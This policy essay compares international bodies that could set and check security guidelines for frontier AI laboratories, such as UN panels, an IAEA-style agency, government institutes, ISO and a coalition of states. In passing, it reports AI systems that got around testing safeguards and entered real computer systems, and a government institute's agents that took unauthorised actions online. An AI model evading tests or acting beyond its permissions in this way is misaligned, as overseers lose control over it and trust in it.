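International inspectors generally need the host government's cooperation, and even states under heavy pressure can withhold it. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA stopped its inspections (IAEA (2026)). Inspectors later returned to some sites, but Iran Daily's *Iran confirms IAEA inspections of nuclear sites last week* reported that a new law required the government to decide on each request with its Supreme National Security Council. In February 2026 the agency stopped all field work because of renewed conflict. Its director general told the board that it had managed one routine inspection by early June (IAEA (2026)).

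An interim peace accord followed that month. Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that the director general said the accord gave inspectors access, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks, and Iran had not said how much survived or where it was.

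The most powerful states have negotiated more lenient terms from the start. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States accept IAEA safeguards under voluntary offers. According to the IAEA, inspectors visit selected facilities, and the state can withdraw material from safeguards as its agreement provides. An equivalent AI agreement might let inspectors test the two-person rule at one American and one Chinese data centre. This would give inspectors practice and might build some trust, but it would provide no evidence about other data centres.

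Formal punishment is unlikely to work against such states. The IAEA can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Trager and colleagues consider this process too political and too slow for AI. Public lists have limits too. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either of its lists in the next two years.

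A historical case discussed by Hatz suggests that powerful states accept limits only when they expect to benefit. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because the two superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. For AI, this is a reason to start with rules that protect each side's own laboratories. For example, each government has reasons to require two approvals for copying model weights, even if the other refuses to do so.

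Some strategists would rely on threats instead. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that Hatz reviews, a state that tried to dominate through superintelligence could expect rivals to sabotage its AI infrastructure. This threat is poorly suited to enforcing a security guideline, because a laboratory that reached SL5 would be harder to sabotage. Sabotage could also start the conflict it was meant to prevent, and it would be far too large a response to a missing approval.

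Other countries can still put pressure on the companies. The EU's AI Office could threaten to fine a developer that sells in Europe unless it hands over its transfer log and the results of a dummy-file test, even if the developer's own government opposes international inspections. Large customers and the countries that host data centres could ask for the same evidence in their contracts. Companies that want to keep those customers have a reason to comply, but secret government projects don't have this incentive because they have no customers.

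## Which international body could do it

A body that only writes security advice needs staff who know how AI laboratories work, and it has to publish before the advice goes out of date. A body that checks compliance also needs legal authority, and it has to keep what it learns about a laboratory's defences secret, even from its own member states. Neither kind of body can do much unless the countries with the leading laboratories join. The useful criteria for comparing candidates are therefore membership, legal authority, technical skill, the ability to keep secrets, and speed.

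### Where governments stand

The United States and China have most of the leading laboratories, and they disagree about whether any international body should govern AI. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026) that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, said rapid progress in AI was no reason to restrict it through international controls.

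In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House favoured cooperation among like-minded countries but complained that too many international efforts promoted burdensome rules or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. The objection is to international control, which leaves some room for technical cooperation. A government that would turn away foreign inspectors might still accept a common security standard, particularly if its own companies had helped write it.

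China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position as long as American opposition makes such oversight unlikely, and nobody has tested whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

Many other governments want more than the United States does. They have backed four main initiatives since July:

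| Date in 2026 | Initiative | Backers | What it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 28 other countries | An organisation with its seat in Shanghai |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Possibly an institution for standards and verification |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies at signing | A common framework for testing models and managing risks |
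| 23 November | Guterres's appeal in Barbados | The UN Secretary-General | A multilateral risk framework within a year |

The September text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), comes closest to proposing a new body. The leaders asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reached agreed levels of capability. Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the backers. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not on the original list, which remains open to others.

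Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, though early press reports counted six countries and ten companies. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on the list. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

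The developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories want to share information about serious incidents and will explore whether they need a new mechanism to do so. They set no deadlines and made no specific commitment to protect model weights from theft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth. The criticism is fair, although the shutdown promise is unusual because it covers models that a company has not released.

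The UN and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used it to urge member states to develop a risk-management framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He listed six parts, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026):

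- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that need help putting all this into practice

The list doesn't name protection against theft, though it would fit under the safeguards. The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Poorer countries will probably expect something like this in return for supporting a security regime. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the deadline.

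### The United Nations

Nearly every country belongs to the UN, which already has two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on the technology's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss what to do about them. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should use both to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

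Neither body can do this alone. The General Assembly asked the panel for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, so the experts can warn that model weights are becoming easier to steal but cannot tell a laboratory to isolate its servers. In a report released in July at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion of AI. The UN can bring in many new countries, but few of their officials are likely to know how a frontier laboratory works.

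Some people want the UN to have a specialised agency for AGI. In 2025 the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents, published a report by a panel of experts on AGI. The panel recommended that the Assembly hold a special session to consider four measures: a global observatory, a certification system for secure and trustworthy AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether a UN AGI agency is feasible. Jerome Glenn, who chaired the panel, also leads the Millennium Project, a futures research group that has promoted such an agency.

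Of these measures, certification is the closest to a security guideline, because a certifier needs written requirements. The agency is further off, since the panel asked only for a feasibility study. A framework convention sets out general duties, and states add detailed protocols later. Protocols can follow quickly, as when states adopted the ozone layer convention in 1985 and its main protocol in 1987, which took effect in 1989. But the first protocol to the 1992 climate convention took effect only in 2005. AI security resembles the ozone case in that a few companies make the product, but the United States supported the ozone treaties.

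Any UN agency would struggle to keep secrets. States compete to place their nationals in UN jobs, and an American laboratory would hesitate to describe its defences to an office that had to report to 193 governments. The UN is better suited to spreading public advice and training regulators.

### An agency on the nuclear model

In 2023 the Pope, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, several companies and some academics proposed an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield accepts that the idea had little substance at the time and tries to develop it. His International AI Agency would have the same three main tasks as the IAEA: setting standards, checking compliance and sharing the technology's benefits. It would supervise companies and data centres directly, whereas the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify countries.

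The agency would grow in stages. National institutes would first test models, then share their data and methods. Governments would turn the results into common standards at the regular AI summits, and monitoring and inspections would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA also started small. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

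Critics object that countries do not agree on the danger of AI, whereas the main powers broadly agreed on the scale of the nuclear problem by 1957, when states founded the IAEA. Belfield replies that the key states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests will provide evidence to settle the remaining disagreements. He concedes that scientists have reached no consensus on the risks of future models.

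Since he wrote, tests have provided some of that evidence. The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems. But the United States, home to most of the companies involved, rejected international controls in the same week. Governments can evidently agree that a danger is real without agreeing on who should deal with it, as in 1946, when everyone understood the power of the atomic bomb but the Soviet Union still rejected the Baruch Plan for international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share an idea of what stability would look like and see a benefit in holding back together.

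Governments would need to agree on less to adopt a security guideline than to limit AI development. Even a government that thinks the warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated does not want a foreign intelligence service to copy its best model.

Belfield argues that inspectors could monitor the training of AI models because it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. This answers another objection, that software is intangible and can't be counted like barrels of uranium, which Belfield accepts is true of a finished model. If the trends of 2024 continued, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 did. It would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, so inspectors could hardly overlook the site.

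This is a good reply for a rule that limits training, but it does little for a rule against theft, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. The reply has also become weaker since 2024. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the largest training runs grew steadily from that level in 2023 to 10,000 times as much in 2030, they would reach about 10²⁷ operations by 2026. Most Claude models Anthropic released this year took less than a tenth of that, and some advanced the frontier. The largest runs may still match Belfield's projection, but inspectors who looked only for those would miss other frontier models. He acknowledges that his proposals would also be less convincing if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

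Some critics say the IAEA has failed and is therefore a poor model. Belfield counters that most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Membership is weak evidence of success, because states also join for technical help, and Iran is a member. The agency's record varies by task. Its inspections work in cooperative states but not in Iran, and its advice on protecting nuclear material took decades to gain force.

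Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds. Her review finds that researchers often use it for purposes that do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology. They draw on it for terms to describe rivalry between states, warnings from failed policies, and a precedent for discussing ambitious proposals. This is a strong argument for studying nuclear history but not for building an AI agency, because one lesson could be that the agency would fail.

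The nuclear bargain is a bigger problem for Belfield's proposal than any of the three objections. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in return for safeguards. An AI agency could similarly offer training, computing power and joint research, which is close to what participants in Bridgetown wanted. Such an offer might persuade Barbados or Kenya, but it gives the United States and China little reason to admit inspectors because they do not need the help.

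Timing may also matter. Zaidi and Dafoe, as summarised by Hatz, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when great powers seriously considered giving up control of a new technology. Support then faded because of Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If this summer's incidents have created a similar opportunity, governments might achieve more by quickly agreeing on a modest guideline than by taking the time to design an inspectorate.

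### The network of government institutes

Government institutes that test frontier models already have much of the skill an international body would need. They work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a network of AI safety institutes. In September 2024, Belfield listed its founders as ten countries and the EU's AI Office. The list included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

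The network could produce a standard without a treaty. If the institutes agreed on the best way to test whether one employee can copy a protected file, and each government put that test into its own rules, the test would become an international standard without an international body ordering anyone to follow it. Companies have a reason to cooperate because they would rather prepare for one set of tests than for a dozen. The Paris Call also asks the network to make test results easier to compare and available to more countries.

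The members are mostly allies, so they can share more than the whole UN could. Belfield gives the example of a company telling one institute when it plans to start training a model. The institutes would need secure systems to share even that date, because it is useful to a competitor.

The institutes specialise in testing models, not in physical security or counterintelligence. Skill at testing does not guarantee good containment, since the British institute's own agents took unauthorised actions on the internet this July. The institutes would need help from agencies such as Britain's NCSC and the American NSA to write a guideline. The network's members could publish good advice within months, but the network has no authority over companies, so governments would have to make the advice binding.

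Belfield suggests giving the AI summits a permanent secretariat. Each host government provides its own, so no permanent body is responsible for checking whether companies and states kept the promises they made at the previous summit. A permanent secretariat could do this with a small staff and no access to secrets.

### ISO and the ITU

American and Chinese experts already work together at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Each country has one member institute, and the American one is a private non-profit, so it can take part even while the White House rejects international controls. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Thousands of auditors already know how to check compliance with their older standard for information security.

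ISO standards are voluntary, but trade law gives them some force. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, countries that regulate a product should generally base their rules on the relevant international standard if one exists. A government that required two people to approve every copy of a model's weights could defend the rule more easily if an ISO standard already included it. However, the agreement applies to goods, and most customers buy access to a model as a service. The agreement also lets countries depart from a standard for national security reasons.

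A typical ISO standard takes about three years to develop, which is too slow for a list of current attack methods. Anyone can buy the finished text, so ISO could publish the open part of a guideline but not a restricted annex. Its committees seek consensus among experts, many of whom work for the companies that would have to pay for the measures. The committees might accept much of SL3 but would be less likely to accept windowless rooms and new chips.

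The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states, and companies can join its technical work. It has experience with network security but little with frontier AI laboratories. It also has a history of political disputes. In 2012, 89 countries signed its revised telecommunications treaty, but the United States and many of its allies refused, partly because they feared it would increase government control of the internet. An AI guideline from the ITU would probably meet the same suspicion.

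### China's organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries have now signed its founding agreement. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It is independent of the UN, although its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

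The World AI Cooperation Organization's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The early promises mainly concern development, such as 5,000 training places that China will offer to developing countries over five years. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no power to inspect laboratories or give orders to companies.

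The organisation's main value for security would be its influence with Chinese laboratories. It could adopt a text close to one from the network of institutes, so that both groups of countries followed similar rules without signing the same document. American companies are unlikely to show their defences to an organisation in Shanghai, especially now that American agencies accuse Chinese firms of copying American models. Chinese companies would have similar doubts about an inspectorate dominated by the United States.

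The two camps partly overlap. Kazakhstan is a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, and its president also signed the September call for control of frontier models.

### A coalition of willing or allied states

Governments that already agree could start without waiting for the others. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway backed both the September call and the Paris Call. None of them is home to a leading frontier laboratory, but a larger coalition could include Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and the EU, which can already fine developers that sell there. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. Such a condition would make the Call enforceable, which it is not now, if the members were willing to lose a supplier that refused.

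Buyers can also act through contracts. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants contracts to include, as a condition of sale, the right to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. A developer can ignore one small customer, but would find it harder to refuse a common contract from 20 or 30 governments. The same contract could require evidence that the developer follows a security guideline.

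Other proposals put the United States at the centre of the coalition. In O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, as described in Hatz's review, members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Belfield goes further and describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models at sites with extensive security. He thinks this would be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than leaving the work to a few companies or a single state.

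A joint project would have fewer sites to defend and could call on several countries' intelligence agencies, but a successful spy would find more of value in one place. Ord's study of the Manhattan Project documents how Soviet spies got past its security. He expects key ideas would leak from a similarly protected AI project and rivals would stay close behind. Countries outside the coalition would also see it as a club that protects its members' lead, a complaint many states have long made about nuclear rules.

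The G20, a group of large economies, could bring the United States and China together, because both are members. Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). G20 decisions need consensus and are not legally binding, so the most likely result would be a short political endorsement of work done elsewhere.

| Candidate | Membership | Legal authority | Technical skill | Keeping secrets | Speed |
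|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | Nearly every state | None over companies | Strong panel, no inspectors | Poor | Already at work, advice only |
| UN AGI agency | Potentially every state | Depends on its treaty | Would have to hire | Poor to fair | Years |
| Nuclear-style AI agency | Broad, but may lack the US or China | Inspections, if members consent | Could recruit from the institutes | Fair, with strict rules | Years or decades |
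| Network of institutes | Ten countries and the EU at the start | None | Best on testing, needs help on security | Good among allies | Months |
| ISO | Most countries, including the US and China | Through laws, contracts and trade rules | Strong on general security | Public texts only | About three years |
| ITU | 194 states | Mostly voluntary standards | Strong on networks | Public texts only | Months to years |
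| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founders, without the US | No announced power over companies | Access to Chinese experts | Little American trust | Still starting up |
| Coalition of states | Whoever agrees | Members' own laws and contracts | Depends on US and British participation | Potentially the best | Months to years |

No candidate does well on every criterion, but drafters could divide the work among several. The institutes and national security agencies could write a first guideline, and willing governments could put it into their laws and contracts. ISO could later turn the stable parts into a standard that Chinese laboratories might also adopt. The UN could help countries without their own experts. Even with this arrangement, nobody would have the right to inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without its government's consent.

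### The case against a new body

Delay is the most serious argument against founding another organisation. Belfield himself expects his institutions to take years or decades, and AI security changes much faster than that. OpenAI's best model in July never beat the British institute's Zero Energy network, but its successors did in every completed run. Delegates who had started negotiating in July would have had to revise their assumptions before finishing a first draft. Governments and companies might also use the negotiations as an excuse to postpone their own measures. Having an existing network draft the guidelines avoids most of this problem, because it requires no treaty, headquarters or budget vote.

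A new body could also serve the wrong interests. Only a few companies know in detail how to protect a frontier laboratory, so their current and former employees would probably write much of the guidelines. They might favour measures that their own companies already have and smaller rivals can't afford. Powerful states could also favour themselves by insisting on reserved seats or on suppliers from their own country. To reduce these risks, the body could publish its reasons for each requirement, require drafters to disclose their financial interests, and bar staff from joining a laboratory for a year or two after they leave. The last measure would make it harder to recruit experts, who can earn far more in industry. ISO, the institutes and the White House face the same risk, so it is a reason to build safeguards into whichever is chosen, not a particular reason to reject a new body.

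The danger of losing secrets to rivals is serious for an inspectorate. It is smaller for a group that writes a public guideline, which needs to know only which kinds of attack work, not which laboratory is vulnerable to them. Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that too much secrecy can damage decision-making inside organisations and destroy the trust that cooperation needs. These points favour starting with a body that holds few secrets and leaving inspections to national regulators.

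The White House Accord came quickly, which fits the argument by supporters of voluntary commitments that companies can act sooner than any international body. But the accord covers only American companies, and the safety frameworks that leading laboratories published before the Hugging Face break-in did not prevent it. Guterres said in September that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

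According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. If a voluntary agreement needs all these companies to sign, it can be only as strict as the most reluctant company will accept.

Some of the companies' leaders want more than voluntary promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, and for secure channels for governments and experts to share new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models, along with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation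 on frontier AI* (2026)). Both men have a commercial interest in rules that also bind their rivals, which is a reason to expect their companies to cooperate.

The institutes can also work on an international guideline while the companies carry out their own commitments. If the institutes published even a short guideline on SL3 next year, the auditors the accord's signatories have promised to hire could check all six companies against the same text.
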